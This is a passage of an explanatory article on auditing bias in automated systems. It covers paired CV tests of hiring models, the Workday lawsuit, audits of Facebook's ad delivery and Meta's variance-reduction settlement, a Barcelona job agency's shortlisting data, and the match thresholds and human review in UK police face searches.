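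The complaint that a trait cannot be separated from the rest of a life is harder to answer. If a tester changes the age on a CV from 30 to 60 but leaves the work history alone, the CV describes a person with three unexplained decades. Galhotra and colleagues acknowledge this problem, which also affected the Rotterdam test. The problem is less visible with race and sex, which can affect which school someone attends, which jobs they are offered and whether they take years off to care for children. A man with the same CV as a woman may have had a different life, so he may not be the right person to compare her with.

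A paired test checks only whether changing one signal on a CV changes the decision. That is close to the legal question of disparate treatment, and it has a clear answer even if nobody can say what a woman's life would have been like as a man. Such a test would have caught the penalty for the word "women's" in Amazon's recruiting tool. But it misses any disadvantage that affected the CV before the employer saw it.

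*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a method that replaces a person's sex, race and age group with those of the most favoured group, scores the person again, and flags the decision if it changes. On US census data, with high income standing in for being hired, correcting the flagged decisions raised the selection ratio substantially but did not bring it up to 0.8, because education, working hours and type of employer still acted as proxies. A system can therefore pass a paired test and still have a disparate impact, which only a comparison of real applicants' results would reveal.

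An employer cannot solve the problem by deleting names from CVs. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites research in which nine models could infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs without names. A thorough tester would also vary colleges, clubs and writing style.

### From the laboratory to a product

Nearly all these tests used a general-purpose model with a prompt that the researchers wrote. A commercial product adds its own instructions, job descriptions and thresholds, and is usually one stage in a longer hiring process. Vohra and Ravikiran say that their study does not certify any system in use as fair or unfair.

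The remedy is to run the paired test on the product with the employer's settings, and to repeat it after every change. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing firm ManpowerGroup, describe how a company might do this. A language model writes CVs without identity signals, then makes copies that each add one, such as age, disability or place of residence. The company's ranking software scores all the CVs against a job description, and nine fairness measures are computed from the scores.

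In their example, with 100 basic CVs and five jobs, the scores and shortlists stayed within tolerance for every signal. Two other measures gave borderline results, one of them on unchanged CVs. Discrimination cannot explain that result, which is a reason to run the test on unchanged CVs first. The example used software representative of such products, so it demonstrates the method but does not show that any product on the market is free of discrimination.

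An outsider usually cannot run this test. Submitting thousands of invented applications to real employers is slow, and the applicant sees only an invitation or a rejection, which may come from a person, a simple rule or a model.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

A lawsuit against Workday, whose software many large employers use to receive and screen applications, shows that a complaint can get far in court before anyone has measured anything. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in federal court in California in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and every employer had turned him down. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to the court's order of July 2024.

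In that order, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims of disparate impact to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would break the law. In May 2025 the court preliminarily certified a nationwide group of applicants aged 40 or over, which allowed them to join the age claim. The court had to decide whether their situations were similar enough to consider together. The tools at issue include Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting. The court later added HiredScore, which Workday had bought. In June 2026 a judge ruled that the company must face class claims on behalf of Black applicants, women and older workers, as Gao and colleagues report. A hearing is due in March 2027.

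None of these rulings found that the software discriminates, and Workday denies that it does. The rejections are weak evidence of discrimination, because many jobs attract hundreds of applicants. Even without discrimination, someone with a 2% chance of success on each application would have a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%, chance of 100 rejections in a row. The rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a machine made the decision, but not that age or race affected it.

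A single pair of applications was better evidence in an earlier case, because the software allegedly followed a fixed age limit. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, for automatically rejecting older applicants, and the company settled. According to the complaint, one woman was rejected, then offered an interview when she reapplied with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details.

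Workday's tools would take more work to test. A paired test could change the graduation year or the name on thousands of applications and count how often the score or recommendation changed, separately for each tool and for a range of employers' settings. That would help show whether signals of age, race or sex affect the results. It would not settle a claim of disparate impact, for which the court needs the selection rates of real applicants and, if they differ enough, the employers' reasons. For example, Skills Match might not use age at all and still score older people lower because they describe the same skills in older terms.

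The published tests of language models cannot fill the gap because they did not test Workday's products, and their results vary with the prompt, the task and the model. GPT-3.5 treated names unequally and GPT-5.4-mini treats them equally, but neither result shows whether Workday's products discriminate.

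## Disparities that appear only in operation

Even a thorough paired test of Workday's software would show only how it scores applications, not which filters an employer uses, how far down a ranked list recruiters read, or whom they call. Budgets, competitors' bids and staff decisions can turn equal scores into unequal results, and a tester can find these disparities only by observing the whole process. Researchers have done this for job and housing ads on Facebook and for the shortlists of Barcelona's public job agency.

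### How Facebook chooses who sees an ad

An advertiser on Facebook writes an ad, sets a budget and describes an audience, such as all adults in North Carolina. The budget rarely covers everyone in it, so Facebook chooses which of them see the ad. Each time a user could see an ad, Facebook runs an automatic auction among the ads aimed at that user. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score.

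The estimated action rate is a model's prediction of how likely the user is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. Facebook usually sets the bids too, within the advertiser's budget.

An auction can turn a small difference in predictions into a large difference in who sees the ad. Suppose an employer bids $5 per click, and the model predicts that 3% of men and 2% of women will click. Ignoring the quality score, the ad is worth 15 cents when the user is a man and 10 cents when the user is a woman. If the best rival ad is always worth 12 cents, the employer wins every auction for men and none for women.

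The same can happen when the predictions are equal. If the model predicts 3% for everyone, but rival ads are worth 12 cents for men and 18 cents for women, only men will see the job ad. A disaggregated test of the model would find nothing wrong, because its predictions are equal and may well be accurate.

In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad, targeted at the same audience, with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people who saw the ad at the smallest budgets and under 45% at the largest. This fits an earlier suggestion that women cost more to reach, so advertisers with small budgets lose the auctions to show them ads. An employer could therefore reduce the share of women who see a job ad just by spending less.

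### Varying only the ad

Ali and colleagues then kept the budget and target audience fixed and changed the ad. They ran the ads at the same time, so all faced the same competition. The viewers of a bodybuilding ad were over 75% male and those of a cosmetics ad were over 90% female, although the researchers had not targeted either sex.

The picture mattered most. When the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours, the proportions of men and women seeing each ad reversed within an hour, with no significant change in how often either sex clicked. The researchers suspected that Facebook was classifying the pictures automatically. To check, they made five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square but the file still contained the picture. The ads with hidden masculine pictures still went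 to more men than those with hidden feminine ones. Because users could not see the pictures, the difference must have come from Facebook's own analysis of the files.

Facebook tells advertisers the sex of the people who see an ad but not their race. The researchers worked around this with North Carolina's public voter records, which include race. They uploaded a list of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, so a viewer's location indicated their probable race. For the housing ads, they repeated the test with the areas swapped, so that local tastes could not explain the result.

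| Ad | Who saw it |
|---|---|
| Jobs in the lumber industry | 90% men, 72% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Janitor jobs | over 65% women, over 75% Black |
| Taxi company jobs | 75% Black |
| Luxury homes to rent | about 73% Black |
| Cheap houses for sale | about 51% Black |

These were the researchers' own ads, so the percentages do not describe lumber or taxi ads in general. They show that an employer's or landlord's ad can reach a narrow audience even when the advertiser chose a broad one. Facebook had recently agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or sex, but this change could not fix a disparity that arises after targeting. The change could make the disparity worse, because advertisers who choose broader audiences leave more of the selection to Facebook.

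### Pairing jobs that need the same qualifications

Facebook could reply that its system shows lumber jobs to people qualified for lumber work, most of whom are men. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* by advertising pairs of jobs that had similar requirements but were at employers, or in industries, with different proportions of men and women.

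| Job | More men | More women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers are women) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (19% of all staff) | Netflix (35% of technical staff) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

If a platform considered only qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach the same share of women. In February 2021 the researchers ran each pair three times on Facebook and three times on LinkedIn, always at the same time and to the same audience. If *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the shares of women among the *n*₁ and *n*₂ viewers of the two ads, and *f* is the share among all viewers combined, the test statistic is

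*Z* = (*f*₁ − *f*₂) / √(*f*(1 − *f*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)).

If there were no real difference, *Z* would fall outside ±1.96 only about one time in 20. In one LinkedIn run, women accounted for 233 of 474 views of the Domino's ad (49%) and 232 of 426 views of the Instacart ad (54%). This gives *Z* a magnitude of about 1.6, so chance could explain the gap.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant difference, and the employer or industry with more women always reached more women. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine differences was significant, and only barely. With nine tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37%.

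The Facebook result is strong evidence against the qualifications defence. The LinkedIn result is weaker evidence of equal treatment, because a gap of less than about 6.5 percentage points would not be significant in a run of the size above. LinkedIn also hid the locations of 31% to 43% of viewers in the runs for which the researchers give figures, and they needed the location to infer a viewer's sex.

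Facebook could still argue that women are more interested in driving for Instacart than for Domino's, and the test cannot rule that out. But that defence would rest on predicted interest rather than ability, and a woman who never sees the Domino's ad cannot show interest in it.

Part of the disparity depended on an option that advertisers choose. The researchers first asked Facebook to find people likely to apply. When they instead asked it to show the ad to as many people as possible, the gaps shrank but remained significant in seven of nine comparisons. Imana and colleagues conclude that Facebook is responsible for the remaining gaps, because the advertiser had not asked it to predict who would respond.

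### The 2022 settlement

In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, over housing ads and settled within a week. The department alleged disparate treatment, because the algorithms relied on protected traits, and disparate impact, because they affected groups differently. Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum penalty under the Fair Housing Act, according to the department's web page on the case. More importantly, it agreed to change how it delivers housing ads. Meta (2023) acknowledged that people's interests and activity could affect which groups saw an ad even when advertisers could not target by sex, age or postcode.

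The result was the Variance Reduction System. It compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, which consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's criteria and has seen any ad on Meta's services in the past 30 days. For each group *g*, let *e* be the group's share of all ad views in the eligible audience and *d* its share of this ad's views. The variance (which is unrelated to the statistical variance that contributes to a model's errors) is

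½ Σ |*e*₍g₎ − *d*₍g₎|.

The variance is the share of an ad's views that would have to move from one group to another for its actual audience to match its eligible audience. If men and women each account for half the eligible views, but 40% of the ad's views go to men and 60% to women, the variance is ½ (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

Meta uses the sex that people state in their profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes, much as the tax researchers did. While an ad is running, the system repeatedly measures the variance and adjusts the bids for potential viewers to reduce it, which offsets the effect of the relevance predictions in the auction.

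The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* states that, by the end of 2023, Meta had to keep the variance at or below 10% for sex in 91.7% of housing ads and for race in 81.0%. These targets applied to ads with at least 1,000 views. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks compliance, but Meta pays it and supplies the summary figures it uses, and Guidehouse runs no test ads of its own.

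### Outside tests of Meta's system

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) published the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They ran each ad twice, once with the housing label that turns the system on and once without it. Meta's rules forbid unlabelled housing ads, so the researchers used ads for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses. They ran 36 pairs, half to measure variance by race and half to measure it by sex.

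Without the system, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The variance by sex needed less correction because it was already below 5% in 15 of the 18 pairs.

The result for race is encouraging but partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible audience, so they estimated its racial make-up by averaging the audiences of ads that ran with the system on. If the system had skewed every ad's audience towards the same wrong mix, the test would still have shown low variance.

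With the correction on, ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12.02%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both groups, so a disparity can shrink even when fewer people in the disadvantaged group see the ad.

The settlement's terms allow this because they count views rather than people. If a landlord's ad appears once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman, the views count as balanced. The terms also count every ad equally, whatever its size. In a sample of 32,867 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing ads are similar, Meta could meet its 81% target for race while leaving most views uncorrected. The researchers describe this as a loophole but do not claim that Meta has used it.

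In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), Meta also promised to extend the system to job and credit ads, where the effect seems much weaker. The audience for the hair product ad was 60% to 65% Black with no label, 55% to 60% with a job or credit label, and 43% to 44% with the housing label. This was only one ad, shown to three audiences, but the results were consistent.

The researchers also tried splitting a $20 budget into four separate $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did for the same money, so the extra cost was not inevitable. But an advertiser would need to know the race and sex of its audience to do this, and setting budgets by race might lead to a claim of disparate treatment. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) recommends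 asking users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see, instead of relying on the platform's predictions of relevance.

The settlement provided for court oversight only through June 27, 2026. Unless the parties extended it, no court now enforces the targets for housing ads, and Meta never had a legal duty to meet them for job or credit ads. Meta requires US advertisers to label housing and job ads and, since January 2025, all ads for financial products. The label helps only if Meta keeps running the system that acts on it. Anyone with an advertiser's account can check whether it does by running the same ad with and without the label.

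### Seven stages at a Barcelona job agency

Once people have found a vacancy or registered with an agency, they may still have to pass several more stages before anyone hires them. Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, finds candidates for employers with the help of a commercial recruitment platform, TalentClue. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, divides the process into seven stages:

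1. An employer submits a vacancy.
2. The agency assigns it to an analyst.
3. The analyst turns the requirements into keywords and filters.
4. The analyst searches TalentClue.
5. TalentClue returns a list of matching profiles.
6. The analyst chooses a shortlist.
7. The employer interviews candidates and decides.

The available filters include sex and age. The agency does not record which filters or keywords an analyst uses, whom the search leaves out, or why an analyst rejects someone. TalentClue's vendor has not told the agency or the auditors how the platform matches and ranks candidates.

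*All Eyes on the Ranker* (Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking matters because small differences in relevance can lead to large differences in attention. It also cites research showing that if a search is biased in which results it finds, reordering them is unlikely to fully correct the bias. Barcelona's analysts cannot shortlist someone the search did not return, just as a police officer reviewing face matches sees only the faces the software found.

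The audit covered about 497,000 entries from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. These shares put women's hiring rate at about 0.93 times men's, but shortlisting rates were less equal.

| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Selection ratio |
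|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women did as well as men for low-paid and part-time jobs, and worse for the others. They were also matched to lower-paid vacancies than men in 15 of 20 sectors, though the difference was significant in only 12. The same person can appear in many entries, so the data are less precise than the number of entries suggests, and 0.786 is barely below the usual warning level of 0.8. Even so, a two-point gap in a dataset this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

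Some of the gap may come from a rule that ignores sex. Candidates with more education were shortlisted at rates about 40% lower than those of high school graduates, perhaps because analysts or employers avoided people who seemed overqualified. Women made up 58% to 62% of candidates in several of the more educated categories, so avoiding overqualified people would disadvantage women.

### How gaps compound or cancel out

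To get a job, a candidate has to pass every stage, so the overall selection ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage:

*R* = *r*₁ × *r*₂ × … × *r*ₖ.

Each ratio must compare only the people who reached that stage. Suppose 10,000 men and 10,000 women register with an agency, and at each of four stages women pass at 0.9 times the men's rate.

| Stage | Men who pass | Women who pass | Men left | Women left | Overall ratio |
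|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search returns their profile | 50% | 45% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| Analyst reads it | 40% | 36% | 2,000 | 1,620 | 0.81 |
| Analyst shortlists them | 50% | 45% | 1,000 | 729 | 0.73 |
| Employer hires them | 10% | 9% | 100 | 66 | 0.66 |

The process as a whole has a ratio below 0.8, although no single stage does. Over seven stages, a ratio of 0.95 at each would give an overall ratio of about 0.70 (0.95⁷). Gaps this small are also hard to detect at a single stage. If 50% of men and 47.5% of women passed a stage, a tester would need about 3,000 people of each sex before the gap exceeded its margin of error.

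Gaps at different stages can also offset each other. If women's shortlisting ratio were 0.786 but employers hired shortlisted women at 1.2 times the rate of shortlisted men, the overall ratio would be 0.94. A similar offset could explain why Barcelona's hiring figures were nearly equal, but those figures are uncertain because the agency does not systematically collect employers' decisions. A later advantage also would not help the women whom an analyst had wrongly left off a shortlist.

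Equal pass rates at a late stage can also hide a fault. If a search returned only the best-qualified women but men with a wide range of qualifications, a fair analyst would shortlist a larger share of the women. Equal shortlisting rates would then suggest the analyst was judging women more harshly.

### The change from 2017 to 2022

The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates in Barcelona narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to under 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, which would have narrowed the gap even if analysts had treated women no better.

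A rough calculation, assuming about as many women as men, puts women's shortlisting rate at about 0.69 times men's in 2017 and 0.87 times in 2022. If the ratio had stayed at 0.69, the fall in the overall rate would have reduced the gap to a little over 3 points. The falling rate therefore accounts for more than half of the narrowing, and the better ratio for the rest. Galdón-Clavell found no documented change to the system that would explain the improvement, and the mix of candidates and vacancies may have changed. An audit that used only the 2022 data would have missed most of the problem.

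### What the Barcelona records cannot show

Galdón-Clavell reports that 24% of the records lack the candidate's gender and 14.5% lack the country of origin. But the audit also counts over 240,000 entries each for men and women, together nearly the whole dataset, so the 24% may refer to a different set of records. The salary comparison must leave out many entries too, because men's overall shortlisting rate was 11.89%, higher than their rate in any of the three salary bands.

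The data contain nobody aged 55 or over, although this age group makes up 15.6% of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach them, or someone may have removed them from the data. Non-binary candidates had a shortlisting rate of 3.51%, but this was about 10 of 285 entries, so the size of their disadvantage is uncertain.

The most serious omission from the data is candidates' skills and work experience. Suppose the vacancies paying €15,000 to €24,000 require five years' experience, which 47% of the men and 37% of the women have. If analysts shortlist 20% of the people with enough experience, regardless of sex, they will shortlist 9.4% of the men and 7.4% of the women. That is almost exactly the gap in the audit, even though the analysts treated equally qualified men and women the same. But the women could just as well have been better qualified than the men, and then their true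 disadvantage would be larger than the gap in the audit.

The audit therefore shows unequal outcomes but cannot show that the agency treated equally qualified people differently. It also cannot establish whether there was unlawful disparate impact, which depends partly on whether the requirements were justified. Galdón-Clavell argues that candidates' preferences cannot explain the gap in full-time jobs, because analysts choose which vacancies to match them with. This claim seems too strong, because analysts work from profiles that may reflect the kind of work candidates have done or want.

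The audit also cannot separate the effects of the candidate pool, TalentClue and the analysts. To do that, the agency would have to log every search and keep a list of the qualified candidates available at the time. It could then compare the share of women among those candidates, in the search results and on the shortlist. A fall between the candidates and the search results would point to the filters or TalentClue's matching, and a fall between the results and the shortlist would point to the analyst's choices.

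## Match thresholds and human checks in UK police face searches

In UK police face searches, people also check the faces that the software returns, and the software's match threshold determines how many they have to judge. In 2024 police raised the threshold on their national system after a test showed that the system produced false matches far more often for some groups than for others. They reversed the change a month later because it gave them fewer suspects.

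### From a photograph to a list of candidates

A search starts with a probe image, a picture of someone the police want to identify. It might come from a security camera, a phone or social media. An operator submits it to the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody images, the photographs police take of people they detain. Software from the company Cognitec scores the stored images for their similarity to the probe. It returns the images with the highest scores, called candidates, and leaves out any that score below the threshold.

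The operator compares the candidates with the probe by eye and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, according to the government's *Summary* (2025) of the system and its testing. The officer is supposed to look for other evidence before acting, because police treat a match as intelligence (a lead to follow up), not evidence.

Police ran 3,360 of these searches in 2014 and 85,000 in 2022, the year after a software upgrade, according to journalist Mark Wilding's *The rise of facial recognition policing* (2026). In the year to March 2026 they ran 291,341, and 74% returned at least one possible match. The last two figures come from police inspectors quoted in *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a blog post by CaraComp, which sells face comparison software.

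A search may miss the wanted person's custody image. If the person has no custody image, every candidate the search returns is the wrong person. Lowering the match threshold makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

### The test of Cognitec's software

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, measured both errors for the Home Office, which published the results in December 2025. The laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test with 401 volunteers from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets. They posed for custody-style photographs, smartphone and camera pictures, and selfies. The laboratory searched for them among about 180,000 real custody images, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white men and women.

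In 3,513 searches, the database also contained a custody-style photograph of the volunteer. The true positive identification rate is the share of these searches that return the right person. In another 3,914 searches, the volunteer was not in the database. The false positive identification rate is the share of these that return anyone.

With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, but without one it also returns candidates for people who are not in the database. The table converts the laboratory's percentages into expected counts per 1,000 searches of each kind for each group.

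| Group | False matches at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 | True matches missed at 0.8 | At 0.85 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 31 | 87 |
| Asian | 40 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 8 | 21 |
| Black | 55 | 6 | 0 | 8 | 32 | 131 |
| Black women | 99 | 12 | 0 | 6 | 20 | 99 |
| Black men | 4 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 47 | 170 |

At a threshold of 0.8, the software finds nearly everyone who is in the database, whatever their group, but its false match rates differ widely between groups. The figure of 55 for Black people combines different rates for women and men and so hides the gap between them, much as error rates by skin type alone hid the worst results in *Gender Shades*. False matches were also more common among younger people, with a rate of 5.2% for those aged 21 to 29 compared with 0.1% for those over 41.

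At a threshold of 0.9, the false matches disappear, but a different disparity appears. The software misses 131 of 1,000 Black people who are in the database, compared with 87 of 1,000 white people and 21 of 1,000 Asian people. Overall, it finds 91.9% of true matches, down from 99.0% at the lower threshold.

The two disparities harm different people. A false match can make an innocent person a suspect. A missed match usually doesn't harm the person in the picture, and it helps them if they are guilty, but it can let down the victim of a crime. Police also use the system to identify missing and dead people, and a miss in those searches could hurt the person's family. Even so, a threshold that produces no false matches and finds 87% of Black people and 91% of white people seems much easier to defend than one that produces 55 false matches for Black people for every 0.4 for white people.

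Police can also choose thresholds other than 0.8 and 0.9. At 0.85, the software still found 97.4% of true matches, and the laboratory found that the remaining differences in false matches were not statistically significant. On photographs like these, the police could have removed most of the disparity while missing few true matches. At 0.7, when volunteers were not in the database, the software returned a wrong person in 51% of searches for Black volunteers and 12% of searches for white volunteers.

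### How much the test can support

Chance does not explain the gap in false matches. The rate of 9.9% for Black women has a standard error of 2.6 points, which puts the true rate between about 5% and 15%. This range is about twice as wide as the usual formula would give for that many independent searches. The extra width is appropriate because the searches used several photographs of each of only 60 women.

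The difference of nearly ten percentage points between Black women and white women is a better figure to quote than the ratio. Reporters calculated that false matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women, but the 0.1% rate for white women amounts to about one false match in the whole test, so one more or one fewer would have changed the ratio enormously.

A false match harms someone in the database who looks similar to the person in the probe image. The two usually belong to the same group, so the number of people wrongly returned from each group also depends on whom the police search for. Using a threshold of 0.7, the National Physical Laboratory worked out who would be the top candidate if the mix of people searched for matched the mix of people arrested.

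| Group | Share of arrests used | Share of wrong top candidates |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 69% | 29% |
| White women | 13% | 14% |
| Black men | 9% | 16% |
| Asian men | 7% | 27% |
| Black women | 1% | 9% |
| Asian women | 1% | 4% |

In absolute numbers, Asian men would be almost as exposed as white men and three times as exposed as Black women, although the software's error rate is highest for Black women. The laboratory concludes that the mix of people in the probe images can matter more than bias in the algorithm. This does not excuse the algorithm, which would turn a group with 7% of the arrests into 27% of the wrong candidates. (The calculation assumes a database with equal numbers from each group, which the real one is unlikely to have.)

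The test photographs were also much better than many police images. Faces were in focus and fully visible, and the photographers retook blurred pictures. A face from a security camera may be dark, turned away or only a few pixels wide. A review in Scotland also found that a "sizeable portion" of stored custody images from 2019 to 2024 were unusable for forensic face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%*. The laboratory warns that scores change with image quality, so police may need a different threshold for real cases.

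The size of the database may matter even more. The national database is about 106 times as large as the test's, and every extra image is another chance of a false match. If each image had the same chance of a false match, a false positive rate of 0.04% in the test would become about 4% in a search of 19 million images. At a threshold of 0.9, the test produced no false matches in 3,914 searches, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08%, which would become roughly 8% at full scale. Real scores will not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the test probably understates how often the national system returns the wrong people from good photographs.

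### Raising the threshold and lowering it again

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the UK's forces, ordered a higher match threshold. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%, forces complained, and the council reversed the order the following month. Wilding and Boffey report this in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, based on police documents they obtained.

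According to the documents, the higher threshold greatly reduced the effect of bias by race, age and sex, but also had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". They record complaints that a once effective tactic now gave results "of limited benefit". Police argue that a lead takes little effort to check and may catch a violent offender, and that trained people can reject a wrong candidate before an arrest. The Home Office also relies on human review, saying that officers review every result and that police reissued their training and guidance after the test.

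Pete Fussey, a former independent reviewer of face recognition at London's Metropolitan Police, asked whether the technology only becomes useful if its users accept racial and gender bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights, and said wrong matches also waste police time.

The laboratory's figures give a rough idea of whether the higher threshold removed good leads or bad ones. Suppose the new threshold was no higher than 0.9 and the software did as well on police images as in the test, finding at least 92% of true matches. Since only 14% of searches returned anyone under the new threshold, at most about 15% of searches (14 / 0.92) had a true match to find. Under the old threshold, 56% of searches returned someone, so at least 41% of all searches, or nearly three-quarters of those that had seemed to produce a lead, must have returned only wrong people.

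Forces may say the higher threshold lost them many real suspects, which is quite possible with blurred images. If so, the software finds a smaller share of true matches in real searches than it did in the test, where it found over 99% at what the *Summary* calls the operational setting. Either most of the leads were wrong or the published accuracy does not apply to police work, and probably both are partly true. The police could find out by checking how many of the candidates that the higher threshold removed were the right person.

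The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold they now use. The claim of "over 99%" suggests a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, because at 0.85 the software found only 97.4%. The share of searches with a possible match rose from 56% before the 2024 change to 74% in the year to March 2026, which also gives no sign of a stricter threshold, though the kinds of images police submit may have changed.

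The people responsible for oversight learned of the bias late. Ministers were told about it in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to a government answer on Parallel Parliament's *Police* page. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, found out roughly a week before the public did. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO called this disappointing, given its regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

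### Human review and the arrest of Alvi Choudhury

In January 2026 two officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old British Asian software engineer, at home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, more than 100 miles away. Choudhury was working when the burglary happened and had never been to Milton Keynes. Police held him in a cell for ten hours before questioning him. Wilding reports that the officers laughed at the lack of resemblance when Choudhury asked whether the man in the picture looked anything like him.

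Choudhury's photograph was in the database because police had wrongly taken him for a suspect in 2021, when someone attacked him on a night out. They released him without charge but kept the photograph. A court had ruled in 2012 that police were unlawfully keeping pictures of people they released without charge, yet later commissioners found that forces still kept most such pictures. Everyone whose picture is kept risks a false match in every later search.

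Thames Valley Police, which was investigating the burglary, wrote that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". It denied racial profiling on the grounds that officers had looked at the images themselves before the arrest. But the officers were only looking at Choudhury because the software had picked him, so their judgement was not separate from the software's. The force had around 40 trained super-recognisers, people with an unusual ability to tell faces apart. None of them saw the images before the arrest, according to a trainer quoted by the New Statesman (2026).

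Bias is a plausible cause of the arrest. In searches for men who were not in the database, the laboratory found false matches 5.3% of the time for Asian men and never for white men, at a threshold of 0.8. But one arrest cannot establish that bias was the cause, since software with equal error rates would still make some false matches.

Review by eye is a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because the software has already picked out the stored faces most like the suspect's. Among 19 million images, there may well be several people a careful officer would mistake for the person in a blurred picture. A check that doesn't depend on appearance works better, and a phone call to Choudhury's employer might have been enough.

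Human review can remove errors without removing the disparity between groups. If officers rejected nine out of ten wrong candidates from every group, false matches at a threshold of 0.8 would fall from 99 to about 10 per 1,000 searches for Black women who are not in the database, and from 1 to 0.1 for white women. Far fewer people would be at risk, but the ratio would be the same. If officers found it harder to tell apart people of another race, the ratio would get worse. The laboratory did not include human review in its test, so its results contain no error rate for this safeguard, which the police rely on.

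According to police documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database as of November 2025. That same month, Wilding writes, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man it had wrongly arrested for stalking offences after a face search listed him as the 32nd candidate. It is unclear whether this search used the national database, so the accounts may not conflict. In the laboratory's test, the right person came first or second in every search the software could process. The 32nd candidate is therefore almost certainly the wrong person if the photograph is good, and if it is bad, the list is little evidence about anyone on it. Two lawyers told Wilding they were working on other claims of wrongful arrest.

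### What the inspectors found

The government asked the police inspectorate for England and Wales, HMICFRS, to examine these searches, including whether the bias had affected people. In 2025 the inspectorate had urged forces to "fully exploit" the technology and to search the available databases before closing a case, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*.

UK police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence, not evidence. Some did not look for enough other evidence before acting, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) describes these findings, drawing on Guardian coverage. Inspectors also found that users had submitted pictures that were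 blurred or showed several faces, that forces still held custody images they should have deleted, and that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

These findings matter because the police had justified the lower threshold by pointing to the checks that follow it. The inspectors do not suggest that most officers skip these checks. But the checks depend on every investigator knowing what a match means, so they will sometimes fail, and the people affected will disproportionately come from the groups with the most false matches.

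Police also do not always record their searches, according to CaraComp's account of the report. Without a record, a person may never learn why the police suspected them, and nobody can count how many people the bias has affected. The lack of reported wrongful arrests in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

Ben Russell, the police chiefs' lead for face recognition, welcomed the inspectors' recognition of the technology's "exciting possibilities" and said police remained committed to using it responsibly. Fussey noted that the law requires meaningful human scrutiny, while the report gives examples of investigators who accepted the computer's suggestions without question.

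### The replacement algorithm

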